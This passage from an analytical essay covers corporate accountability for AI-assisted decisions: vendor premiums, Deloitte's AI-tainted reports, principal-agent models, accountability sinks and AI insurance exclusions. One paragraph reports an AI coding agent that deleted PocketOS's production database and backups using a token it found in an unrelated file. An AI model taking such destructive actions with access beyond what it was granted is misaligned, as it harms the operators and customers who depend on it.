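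The lapse is puzzling under Klein and Leffler's formula. Tadros and Karp put Deloitte's contracts with the department since 2021 at almost A$25 million, or very roughly A$5 million a year. If a tenth of that was premium, then at an interest rate of 10% the department's business was worth A$5 million to Deloitte, about fifty times the refund. Using AI on the citations probably saved a few days' work, so a vendor that weighed those figures would not have taken the risk.

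However, the formula treats the vendor as a single person. The staff who save themselves a few days' work don't own the premium, and Deloitte's partners can't watch everything they do. Deloitte has the same principal–agent problem with its staff that clients have with Deloitte, so a client who pays for its reputation can still get careless work.

Deloitte's size also doesn't guarantee that a client can recover its losses. According to the letterhead of the apology, a scheme under professional standards legislation limits Deloitte's liability, and each national firm answers only for its own acts. Deloitte's worldwide revenue of US$70.5 billion is therefore not available to cover losses from a report written in Canberra.

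Deloitte later faced a larger penalty from another client, Western Australia, which had paid it A$166,000 for a study on merging three universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes invented references and a total cost given as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. After critics found the references, Deloitte called them minor errors. The state first told Deloitte to correct the report, then asked for its money back, and in November 2026 suspended it from government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026). The guarantee depends on vendors losing future sales in this way. The study dates from 2025, so it doesn't show that Deloitte failed to learn from the federal refund.

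Other clients have been slower to punish errors. The federal department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". A Canadian province paid C$1.6 million for a Deloitte health report. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) says the report cited fake studies under real researchers' names. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that internal emails show Deloitte helped the government write its response to the newspaper investigating the report. A client that has relied on a report has its own reasons to play down the errors. It may also have no better vendor to turn to, since Stanciuc notes that KPMG and PwC, two of Deloitte's main rivals, had similar problems in 2026.

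Hiring a famous vendor got the Australian department a corrected report, an apology and a refund of about a fifth of its money, but it did not prevent the errors. A premium therefore doesn't ensure careful work. Famous vendors may still make fewer mistakes than cheap ones, but a handful of scandals can't show whether they do, because journalists rarely investigate small consultancies.

### Telling the two views apart

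The department's choice of Deloitte is consistent with either view. Officials may have wanted the most reliable review, or a vendor that would take the criticism if the review went wrong, and much of the criticism did fall on Deloitte. Both views predict that well-known vendors charge more, and that the premium is largest where buyers can't check the work, because that is where vendors most need a reason to be careful and managers most need a defence. A buyer who calls a vendor "safe" could mean safe for the company or for the buyer.

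Both can be true of the same purchase. In the example of the two vendors, the company paid €3 million extra, of which €1 million bought reliability and €2 million bought the manager's safety. The practical task is to estimate that split, and the two views differ on several things that researchers could observe:

| What to observe | If buyers pay for protection | If the vendor is worth its price |
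|---|---|---|
| Owners spending their own money | Most choose the cheaper vendor | They pay the premium too |
| Results after the purchase | No better with famous vendors | Better by enough to cover the extra price |
| Superiors stop treating failures with unknown vendors more harshly | Managers switch to cheaper vendors | Purchases stay the same |
| The manager can test quality, but superiors can't see the test | The premium survives | The premium shrinks to the difference in cost |
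| A famous vendor's bad work becomes public | Managers stay while their peers stay | Customers leave |
| Managers say anonymously which vendor was best | Many name one they didn't buy | Most name the one they bought |

None of these tests rules out other explanations. Owner-run companies are usually smaller, so a failure costs them less and they may sensibly buy cheaper products. A fair comparison would need owners and managers with similar projects.

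Results are hard to compare because companies don't hire consultants at random. A company in trouble may recover without help, and one that is already growing may keep growing. Bijnens and colleagues therefore compared Belgian companies that hired consultants with similar companies that hadn't. Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the consultants knew anything new, because results also improve when a consultant's endorsement ends an argument that was costing the company money.

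A manager who had already decided what to do before hiring consultants may have wanted a scapegoat or may have needed help carrying out a good plan, so the timing proves little. A better test would be whether the company was worse off for having paid the fee.

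## The view that AI analysis leaves a person owning the choice

People who hold that someone must still own a decision after AI has done the analysis often quote a photographed page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. According to the page, a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

The evidence for the 1979 date is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the photograph to a tweet from February 2017. The person who posted it said it came from internal training in 1979, and later said a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times and found no trace of it. That proves little, because IBM's branch offices often produced material that nobody archived, but the date still rests on one person's word. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's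 website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and gives no further reference. The best-known saying about safe purchases and the best-known one about computers and decisions are therefore both associated with IBM, and nobody seems to know who wrote either.

Today's supporters of this view let the computer do far more than the 1979 line implies. "Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not," the consulting firm Accenture and the Wharton School wrote in a 2026 report. *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the report's view that AI removes limits on how much analysis a company can do, but people still have to decide what matters and own the outcomes. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), another article on IBM's site, argues that human judgment becomes more important as AI agents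 improve. *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026) reports that the head of Taktile, which sells software for automated decisions, thinks companies still need human review wherever judgment matters.

Most of these people sell AI or advice about it, and sellers benefit when customers accept responsibility for the outcome. For now, though, most companies seem to act on the same view. BCG's *What happens when AI stops asking permission* (2025) cites a global survey that BCG ran with MIT Sloan Management Review, in which only 10% of organisations had handed decision-making powers to AI. Respondents expected the figure to reach 35% within three years, so many of them evidently don't think a person has to make every decision.

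### Something to lose

The 1979 line is an argument about sanctions. Accountability works partly through the threat of punishment, which requires having something to lose. The manager in the two-vendor example had a job worth €400,000. Carlos Abarca paid a personal fine after TSB's IT failure. An AI system has no career, savings or liberty to lose, so nobody can make it more careful by threatening it or punish it after a failure.

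On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which runs a platform for car rental companies. According to Aquino, the agent hit a login credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Thirty hours later the founder, Jeremy Crane, was still working to restore his customers' service. There were no consequences for the agent, and the customers could only complain to Crane.

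An August 2026 essay on AIhub goes further and denies that the machine decides at all. It argues that what looks like a system's decision always comes from objectives, limits and permissions that people chose. That is partly convincing for PocketOS, since somebody had left the token where the agent could find it. But nobody chose the deletion, and tracing a failure back to human choices may identify a dozen people without showing which of them should answer for it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Blame could have fallen on the safety driver, the engineers, Uber's leaders or the regulators who had allowed the tests, among others. Prosecutors eventually charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

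A company can avoid some of this confusion by naming the owner before anything goes wrong, as TSB's risk register did. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warned that accountability shared among everyone often ends up as none. Without a named owner, the blame may go to whoever is least able to refuse it. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports that non-technical decision makers often want to put the liability on the company's technical staff.

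One objection is that the firm behind the AI has plenty to lose. The consultancy Elixirr cites a fatal 2019 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot, in which a jury found Tesla partly liable and awarded more than $240 million in damages. The seller of an AI system also risks losing future sales, which is how a price premium encourages careful work in Klein and Leffler's account.

But the seller has little at stake in any one purchase. Suppose a company pays €100,000 a year for an AI system, and €20,000 of that is profit above the seller's normal return. At an interest rate of 10%, the customer is worth €200,000 to the seller. If a bad recommendation wastes €2 million, the seller loses at most €200,000, and only if the customer finds out and leaves. A seller with thousands of customers therefore has a strong reason to make its system accurate on average, but a weak reason to care whether it is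 right about one company's payroll software. The manager risks twice as much as the seller, which is probably most of what they have.

Punishing the firm that runs the system doesn't help much either, because that firm is often the buyer. The fine would fall on shareholders who have already paid for the bad purchase, and they would still want someone inside the company to explain it.

The sanctions argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the 1979 line. Someone other than the machine has to be answerable, but a computer could still make the choice. For a single purchase, a manager inside the company usually has the most to lose and knows best what the company needed. The company could let the system pick the vendor and hold a manager accountable for allowing it.

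The two-vendor example is also awkward for supporters of this argument, because the threat of punishment led the manager to choose the worse vendor. A system with no job to lose would not have had that reason to avoid B.

### When accountability makes decisions better

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, reviews psychological research on how having to explain oneself affects a person's thinking. It concludes that only some kinds of accountability produce more careful and self-critical thought. Such thought is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, know the subject reasonably well, have a legitimate reason to ask, and judge how the decision was made rather than how it turned out.

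Accountability has different effects when those conditions change. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view instead of thinking the question through. People who have already committed to a decision put their effort into defending it. Those who must answer for results may also stick with a failing course longer than those who must answer for their reasoning. Even the best kind of accountability doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to do better, however hard they try.

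The manager choosing between A and B decides under close to the worst conditions, knowing that their superiors trust the famous vendor and will ask questions only if the project fails. Abarca's case was more mixed, because the regulator criticised his reasoning, especially his reliance on the supplier's letter. That kind of scrutiny should improve decisions, but it came after the migration had failed. If the board had asked in early April 2018 why he was satisfied with the letter, it might have learned something in time.

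Accountability is a reason to keep a person in charge only if the company asks the right questions early enough and the person feels that the work is theirs. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* describes an experiment in which managers checked a piece of work for errors. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced it, another that an "AI employee" named ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee had. Among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those told that an "AI employee" had done the work caught 16% fewer errors than those told that an AI tool had.

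Emma Wiles, one of the researchers, explained this using the example of a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may start to think Steve did. The result covers only error checking, which is one part of owning a decision, and the 16% applies only to companies that had already gone some way towards treating AI as staff. Still, a company that records a manager as the owner of an AI-prepared choice can't assume the manager will check it as an owner would. Shadman Zafar, the head of an investment firm, told TechTarget that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves the machine's output, is the "comfort food" of AI governance. He thinks companies use it to avoid the harder work of designing a proper system.

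### Deciding how much a failure matters

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have a different reason for thinking that people will stay involved. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), they treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, where prediction means using available information to fill in missing information. They use "judgment" for the separate step of working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

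Even if an AI system predicted both vendors' failure rates correctly, the choice between them would still depend on how much a failure would cost the company. Vendor A is the better buy only if that cost is more than €40 million on top of the lost project. Someone has to put a figure on it, including the loss of things with no market price, such as customers' trust.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a more formal paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, models a choice between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the circumstances. Judgment takes effort because the decision maker has to work out what the risky action would be worth in each situation. The paper finds that better prediction makes judgment more valuable, as long as judgment isn't too difficult. A buyer who can't tell which situation they are in will act the same way in all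 of them, so there is little point in working out the best response to each. That effort becomes worthwhile once a machine can predict the situation. Accenture and Wharton similarly claim that leadership becomes "more consequential" as AI improves, though the model gives a reason for it.

However, a person doesn't have to judge every case. Suppose a bank decides that refusing an honest card payment costs it €5 in goodwill and accepting a fraudulent one costs €95. The best rule is to refuse any payment with more than a 5% chance of fraud, and a computer can apply that rule to millions of payments without asking anyone. MIT CISR, a research centre that studies how companies use IT, describes companies that allocate decisions by how ambiguous and risky they are. Some of them automate well-defined decisions within set limits, even when errors are costly. At the New Zealand telecoms company One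 NZ, AI agents resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in its app.

A vendor purchase is harder to automate this way. A company may replace its payroll system once in ten years, and the cost of a failure differs each time, so the company can't set the values once and reuse them.

The stronger objection is that AI can now do much of the judging too. Pearce told Bonderud in 2025 that AI can't handle ethical dilemmas. Bonderud explained that such tools look for the most efficient path instead of the most ethical one. That fits older optimisation software better than today's language models, which readily weigh conflicting aims and point out ethical problems a manager has missed. A system can also estimate a company's values from its past choices, which turns judgment, in the economists' narrower sense, into another prediction.

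That method has a particular weakness in purchasing. Suppose a company's managers have often paid €3 million extra to cut the chance of failure by five percentage points. A system that assumes those choices served the company will infer that a failure costs the company at least €60 million, because 5% of €60 million is €3 million. If the true figure is €20 million and the managers were protecting themselves, the system will wrongly recommend famous vendors to the next manager, with data that appear to support the advice. A better system might estimate the cost of a failure directly, or allow for the managers' motives, but someone would have to realise that the past purchases were suspect.

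The argument that only people are able to judge is getting weaker. A better reason for keeping people involved is that the money belongs to the owners, who are entitled to say which risks they want to take with it, even if a machine could guess their answer. The manager who signs the contract doesn't have to do the judging, though, because a board could set the cost of a failure and the manager could apply it. The owners' right to decide also doesn't show that a person who approves a machine's estimate of that cost is really making the choice.

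### The same manager with a better analysis

If a person has to answer for the choice, they will still consider the risks to themselves. This is the reason to doubt that AI analysis would change what companies buy, and the two-vendor example shows how strong that reason is.

Suppose an AI system goes through B's past projects and finds that a third of the failures had a cause that can't occur at this company. B's failure rate here is then 10%, the same as A's, and B is still €3 million cheaper. The manager's 0.1% share, the €400,000 job and the superiors' reactions don't change.

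| | Vendor A | Vendor B before the analysis | Vendor B after the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Company's expected gain | €8m | €10m | €11m |
| Manager's 0.1% share | €8,000 | €10,000 | €11,000 |
| Chance that the project fails and the manager loses the job | 1% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Expected cost of losing the job | €4,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 |
| Manager's expected gain | €4,000 | −€20,000 | −€9,000 |

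The manager still buys A. The company now loses €3 million on average from this choice, up from €2 million, so the analysis has made the defensive decision more expensive without preventing it.

How reliable would B have to be? If B fails with probability *p*, the company's expected gain is €13 million − €20 million × *p*, and the manager gets 0.1% of that. The expected cost of losing the job is 50% × €400,000 × *p*. So the manager's expected gain from B is

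€13,000 − €220,000 × *p*

which is more than the €4,000 from A only if *p* is below about 4%. The unknown vendor would have to be cheaper than the famous one and fail less than half as often.

People who run AI projects in large companies also say that analysis is seldom the obstacle. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Close to zero'*, reports on a panel that Fortune held in October 2026. Marc Warner, Accenture's chief technology officer, said the number of large organisations that had truly rebuilt themselves around AI was "basically close to zero". He called such efforts "politics projects" and said he had thought of them as technology projects until recently. Greg Ulrich of Mastercard said nobody had solved the politics of large organisations, though his company gives AI projects the chief executive's backing and weekly updates.

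Accenture sponsored the event and sells help with reorganising companies, so Warner had a reason to say that technology is the easy part. Ulrich's remark deserves more weight because Mastercard is on the buying side. But "politics" could mean something other than fear of blame, such as rivalry between departments or worry about job losses. Ulrich also said that if a company speeds up one step of an 80-step process, work piles up at the next, which has nothing to do with politics.

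When an audience member asked who is responsible if an AI agent goes wrong, Warner said there was no single clean answer. In general, he thought, the business owner answers for the agent's value, the technologist for whether it works, and the head of information security for its security. He advised most companies not to worry much about "the blame game" yet and to give people credit for trying things, except after critical incidents such as a major security breach. This advice would encourage managers to run small pilots, but it would do less for a manager choosing a €7 million vendor, who may reasonably expect superiors to treat a failure there as one of the exceptions.

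The weak point in this argument is the assumption that superiors would react as before. With B's failure rate at 10%, the manager would choose B if the chance of dismissal after a failure fell from 50% to below 17.5%. Without the analysis, it would have to fall below 10%, the chance of dismissal after a failure with A. So with better analysis, the manager could choose B, the unknown vendor, even if superiors remained somewhat less forgiving of its failures than of those of A, the famous one.

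Superiors are more likely to forgive a failed purchase if they have seen the analysis themselves. If only the manager reads the report, the superiors are left to judge the choice by its result. If they read it before the purchase and agree that B is the better buy, they are judging the reasoning, as Lerner and Tetlock recommend, and they will find it harder to ask after a failure why anyone chose B.

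## The view that AI advice would change who really decides

A manager who buys from vendor B because an AI system's analysis favoured it still signs the contract and answers for it, but it is less clear that the manager made the choice. The best argument that AI will change who decides is that managers will approve choices they have no way of judging, even though their names will stay on companies' risk registers.

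### Approving what one cannot judge

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 economics paper by Aghion and Tirole, describes this situation with human advisers. It separates *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over it. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A superior can always say no, but seldom has reason to if the proposer knows much more and wants roughly the same thing.

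In their model, a superior asks an adviser to find a project among several candidates that at first look alike to both of them. The superior learns enough to judge the projects with probability *E*, and the adviser with probability *e*. If the superior can judge, they pick the best project for the company, whatever the adviser proposes. If only the adviser can judge, the adviser proposes the one they prefer, and the superior approves it because it is probably worth something and a blind choice could be disastrous. If neither can judge, nothing goes ahead. The adviser therefore decides in a fraction (1 − *E*)*e* of cases.

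Suppose the superior can judge 60% of cases and a human adviser 50%. AI then takes over the adviser's analysis and can judge 95%. The superior relies on it and checks less, so *E* falls to 30%.

| | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Superior can judge (*E*) | 60% | 30% |
| Adviser can judge (*e*) | 50% | 95% |
| Superior decides | 60% | 30% |
| Adviser decides | 20% | 66.5% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 20% | 3.5% |

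The adviser's share of decisions rises from 20% to about 67%, although the superior still approves every project and the organisation chart stays the same.

These numbers are invented, but *E* could fall that far even if the superior isn't lazy. Let *B* be the profit from the project that is best for the company, and α the fraction of it that the company gets, on average, from the adviser's favourite. The company gets *B* if the superior can judge the projects and an average of α*eB* if not, so being able to judge is worth (1 − α*e*)*B*. If α is about 71%, raising *e* from 50% to 95% cuts that value in half, from 64% of *B* to 32%. If each extra check is tiresome in proportion to the amount of checking already done, the superior would then do half as much.

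The company doesn't necessarily lose when the superior checks less. With the same α, its expected profit rises from about 74% of *B* to 77.5%, and the superior has time for other work. If the adviser's favourite project were worth less than about 65% of the best one, the same fall in checking would reduce expected profit. Real authority could therefore move to the AI without necessarily making decisions worse.

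In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser has private reasons to prefer one project, such as perks, career prospects or an easier job. An AI system has no career, but its recommendations can still be biased. If its supplier also sells one of the products, or earns a commission on it, some real authority passes to the supplier. If the manager worded the question to get a particular answer, the manager keeps that authority. If the system favours vendors that people have written about a lot, nobody in particular holds it.

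Aghion and Tirole also found that superiors approve more without checking when they have too much to supervise or too little time. AI could make both problems worse because it produces proposals quickly. If it doubled the number of proposals a superior received and the superior spent the same total effort on them, *E* would fall from 30% to 15%, and the adviser would decide about 81% of cases. Time pressure has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it as it is.

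### When following the advice is the safe choice

Fear of blame can also shift the decision from the manager to an AI system, even if the manager knows enough to judge. In the two-vendor example, the manager bought A because the chance of dismissal was 10% if A failed and 50% if B failed. Suppose the manager's superiors know that an AI system recommended B. If they come to treat B as the normal choice, and the chance of dismissal after B fails drops below 10%, the manager buys B.

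The recommendation can also make A riskier for the manager. If the manager overrides it by buying A and A then fails, superiors can easily ask why. Suppose this raises the chance of dismissal after A fails from 10% to 50%. The manager's expected gain from A then falls from €4,000 to −€12,000. The manager will buy B as long as the chance of dismissal after B fails is below about 37%, which is more than three times the original 10% for A.

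Here the advice helps the company, because B is the better buy by €2 million. But the manager would face the same pressure to follow the advice if it were wrong. Suppose the manager knows that B has never connected its software to a warehouse like this company's, and that its real chance of failure here is 40%, not the 15% the system estimated. Superiors dismiss the manager after 10% of failures if the manager followed the system, and 50% if the manager overrode it.

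| | Override: buy A | Follow: buy B, as the system sees it | Follow: buy B, as the manager sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Company's expected gain | €8m | €10m | €5m |
| Manager's 0.1% share | €8,000 | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| Expected cost of losing the job | €20,000 | €6,000 | €16,000 |
| Manager's expected gain | −€12,000 | €4,000 | −€11,000 |

On average, following the advice leaves the manager €1,000 better off and the company €3 million worse off. B is the better buy for the company only if its failure rate is below 25%, but the manager will buy it at rates up to about 42%. Between those rates, the manager makes a defensive decision, and the AI system protects the manager from blame as the famous vendor did.

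A manager in this position could explain the warehouse problem to superiors before signing, and they might then treat a failure with A more kindly. This works if the manager can document the problem, but it works badly for a hunch based on twenty years of dealing with warehouses, which may be the manager's most useful contribution.

Some workers already describe this pressure. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in American healthcare, finance and management who used AI systems in their jobs. A recruiting director said the system's recommendation was the starting point, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A radiologist, by contrast, said the doctor makes the final call and the software stays in the background. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to workplace expectations. Doctors evaluate and override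 the software as part of their normal work, while the recruiting director's team asks anyone who disagrees with it to explain why. Only five of the 16 worked in management, so the interviews don't show how common the recruiting director's experience is.

Experiments have tested whether people blame someone less for following a machine, but this mechanism only requires managers to expect that they will. It would also grow stronger if many companies consulted the same few systems, because their managers would tend to be wrong about the same vendors at the same time. In the herding model, a manager looks weaker after failing alone than after failing along with others, which looks like bad luck.

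AI advice, like consultants' advice, protects a manager only if superiors believe that the manager didn't arrange it. A manager can keep rewording a question to an AI system until the answer favours the preferred vendor, whereas doing the same with consultancies would leave a series of invoices. Once boards realise how easy this is with AI, they will probably give its advice little weight unless someone other than the manager sets the question and keeps a record of every answer.

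### Decisions that nobody answers for

If superiors excuse a manager for following an AI system's advice, and nobody can punish the system, a failed purchase may leave nobody accountable. Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, calls this kind of arrangement an *accountability sink* in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*. He describes it as "a handy sink into which negative feedback can be poured" without any effect (quoted in Nehrlich, 2024, *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies*).

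Davies tells McKenzie in *Balancing control and chaos, with Dan Davies* that an accountability sink has two parts. The first is a process, such as a rulebook or an algorithm, that makes a decision so that no individual has to. Davies thinks there are very good reasons for having one, including consistency and efficiency. The second part blocks feedback, so people harmed by the decision cannot appeal against it or reach anyone able to change it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest later finds that the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to tell the executive about the effect of the cut.

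Davies also proposes a rule that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. By that rule, the superior who approves 67% of projects without being able to judge them is barely accountable for them, even if the risk register lists the superior as accountable. The rule also implies that a 21-year-old banker whom Lee and colleagues interviewed isn't accountable for her customers' loan decisions. Software approves or refuses the loans, and she has to explain the refusals without knowing the reasons.

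Accountability sinks can form without anyone planning them. Davies told McKenzie that answering for things one can't change is among the most horrible experiences at work, so people naturally build structures that divert the accountability elsewhere. The harm comes later, because complaints are also how the top of an organisation learns that something unusual has happened. Without them, it keeps applying a rule that no longer fits. McKenzie gives an example from the American student aid system, where people were told to email a help centre under a special procedure. About 70,000 emails went unread, and it took a year for anyone to notice.

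Mistakes could go unnoticed just as easily at a company that chose vendors this way. If its AI system kept recommending a vendor whose product failed, and superiors excused every manager who had followed the advice, managers would have little reason to report the pattern.

Companies could do all this before AI by hiring consultants as scapegoats. Davies, in *Conned*, a review of a book on the consulting industry, thinks politicians are even more tempted to do this than middle managers are. On this view, AI gives managers a cheaper and faster version of a service some already buy.

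Other writers instead expect people to keep the blame after they lose the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. AIhub adds that such a person prevents many failures by quietly correcting the system, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this would lead superiors to check even less. The programmer Kyle Kingsbury, whom Willison (2026) quotes, expects companies to employ some people as "meat shields", who answer for the machines they supervise. He mentions lawyers whom courts have penalised for filing material that an AI system made up.

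In both outcomes, someone else has the real authority. Which outcome a company gets depends on whether superiors and courts accept "the system recommended it" as an excuse. The manager in the two-vendor example would be worse off as a meat shield than before, because the manager would still have €400,000 at risk but could no longer protect it by choosing well.

### Insurance in place of an owner

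Davies (2025) does not think naming an individual is much of a remedy. *Beyond Accountability* asks whether the old line about computers and management decisions is true, and his summary of the essay calls individual accountability for collective decisions "a bogus exercise". If he is right, companies could stop pretending that one manager made the choice and instead arrange for someone to pay when it goes wrong.

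In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) presents and then answers the argument that AI can be treated like other machines. On this argument, nobody tries to hold an autopilot accountable, and the law instead pursues the people and organisations that built or used it. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis notes that companies have handed work to staff and suppliers for decades. He argues that giving it to an AI agent is neither wise nor reckless in itself, because the task and the controls matter more.

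Insurance would address the earlier objection that the seller of a €100,000 AI system has little at stake in any one purchase. An insurer that promised to refund B's €7 million price after a failure would stand to lose €7 million, so it would have a reason to check the purchase carefully. At a 15% failure rate, the fair premium would be €1.05 million. If the insurer discovered the warehouse problem and put the rate at 40%, the premium would be €2.8 million. The board would see the quote before signing and would not need to trust the manager or the AI system.

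Insurers have mostly moved in the other direction. According to the law firm Fenwick, some have begun to grant AI cover explicitly, but exclusions are more common. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes much of the standard wording in American policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims such as injury and property damage. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a model trained on data that can create content or responses. This definition would include a chatbot that writes a purchasing memo.

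Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, says in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies may still pay for some AI losses. For example, cyber or property insurance might cover losses when a logistics platform fails and disrupts a company's supplies.

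The general liability forms hardly affect the two-vendor example, since those policies aren't meant to refund bad purchases. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley matters more. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, it applies to directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues executives personally, and to cover for professional errors. It excludes any claim arising from the use of AI by any person or entity. If an executive with such a policy followed an AI system's advice and shareholders then sued, the policy would not cover the claim. Read literally, the exclusion could also apply to an executive who relied on a consultant's report, if the consultant had used AI as Deloitte did in Australia. The exclusion therefore puts more of the risk back on a named person, which is the opposite of what the insurance argument requires.

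This may be a stage on the way to a proper market. Fenwick compares it with cyber insurance, where insurers at first covered hacking by accident, under policies that didn't mention it, then excluded it, and later sold separate cover for it. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co says the new forms will help insurers define and price the risk.

AI may be harder to insure than most business risks because many customers rely on the same system, and suppliers who offered indemnities would face the same difficulty. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 customers and earns €20,000 a year from each in profit above the normal return, or €20 million in all. If one flaw leads a tenth of them to waste €7 million each on the same vendor, the supplier would owe €700 million, or 35 years of that profit. Any supplier would want to cap its indemnity, much as a professional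 standards scheme caps Deloitte's liability in Australia. The larger the possible loss, the more of it the customer would bear, and its shareholders would again look for someone to question.

DeBardeleben answers that the liability argument is partly right, but that liability alone takes effect too late. A company that knows it will have to pay for failures must set limits and require reviews before the AI acts, or the liability will matter only when investigators arrive. Somebody has to set those limits, so even a fully insured company would need people who understand what they are approving.

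### Paying someone to keep checking

The most direct reply to Aghion and Tirole's argument comes from their own model, in which a superior with more at stake checks more. In the earlier example, the superior would have to be able to judge about 79% of cases to bring the AI adviser's share of decisions back down to 20%. On the same assumption about the cost of checking, that would require the superior's stake to be about 2.6 times as large.

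Raising the amount of checking from 30% to 79% would be a poor use of an owner's money, because the extra effort would outweigh the extra profit. The superior in the model keeps the project's profit, so 30% is already the right amount. But a real manager does all the work of checking and gets perhaps 0.1% of the benefit, so will check far less than an owner would want. Paying managers for finding faults in AI advice could close that gap, though it wouldn't restore the old division of decisions.

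A superior can also make a few checks more effective. Aghion and Tirole suggest that superiors build a reputation for overruling advisers only in important matters. A superior who knows only that one of the candidate projects would lose money can refuse to approve any of them until the adviser produces evidence that rules out the losing one. For a vendor purchase, the manager could require the AI system to show, from customers' records, that B's software has run in a similar warehouse.

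Companies could also adjust how much weight they give to AI advice. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule that blends the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process and shifts the weights as evidence of the AI's reliability comes in. In simulations it did better than simpler rules when the AI was good, improving or fragile, but when the AI was persistently poor, a rule that immediately fell back on the independent process did best. Blending suits decisions about amounts, such as how much of a portfolio to hold in shares. It doesn't suit choosing a vendor, because a company can't buy 70% of one payroll system and 30% of another, but the company could still use the weights to decide which advice needs a second opinion.

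AI can also help the superior check advice. If a second system made checking easy enough for the superior to judge 90% of cases, the adviser would decide fewer than 10%, a smaller share than the human adviser did. But two copies of one model will often make the same mistake. DeBardeleben therefore recommends that the process that proposes an action should never be its only approver or auditor.

Incentives may matter less than access to the facts. As a young economist, Davies wrote a paper on Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, made huge losing bets on Japanese shares. Davies treated the collapse as a principal–agent problem, because Leeson shared in the profits and bore none of the losses. He told McKenzie that when he reread the paper ten years later, he thought he had got nothing right. Head office in London had all the formal authority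 it needed, but it kept sending money on the basis of false reports that Leeson faxed over and nobody questioned.

Organizations that outsource can also slowly lose the ability to check. *The Big Con* (2023), the book by Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington that Davies reviewed in *Conned*, argues that governments which rely on consultants lose the competence to direct them, because "the less a government rows, the less it learns". Davies agrees, and mentions a British transport department that could no longer run a tender. A company that stopped doing its own vendor analysis could lose its competence in the same way. In the model, its cost of checking would rise every year, and it would eventually have nobody who could run Dixon's independent process.

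This would be hard to see from outside. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their advisers, but they warn that advisers may hold back proposals they expect their superiors to reject. If a manager overrides an AI system in 2% of cases, the advice may be excellent, or the manager may have stopped reading it. The system may also have learned what the manager likes to approve, in which case the manager has more influence than the count suggests. Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whom people court. If vendors begin to spend less on dinners for heads of IT and more on getting AI systems to mention their products, that would suggest they think AI advice has more influence over purchases than it used to.

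## Evidence on what buyers get from expensive vendors

How much AI advice could improve company purchases depends on how well managers buy without it. That is hard to measure because nobody sees how a rejected vendor would have performed. Researchers have instead asked managers about their motives, followed companies that hired consultants, and checked the returns of investment firms that pension funds hired, fired or passed over.

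### Managers who admit to defensive decisions

Artinger and colleagues explained to 950 managers in a German public administration what a defensive decision was, then asked how many of their own 10 most important decisions in the past 12 months "had a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. Senior managers reported about as many as junior ones.

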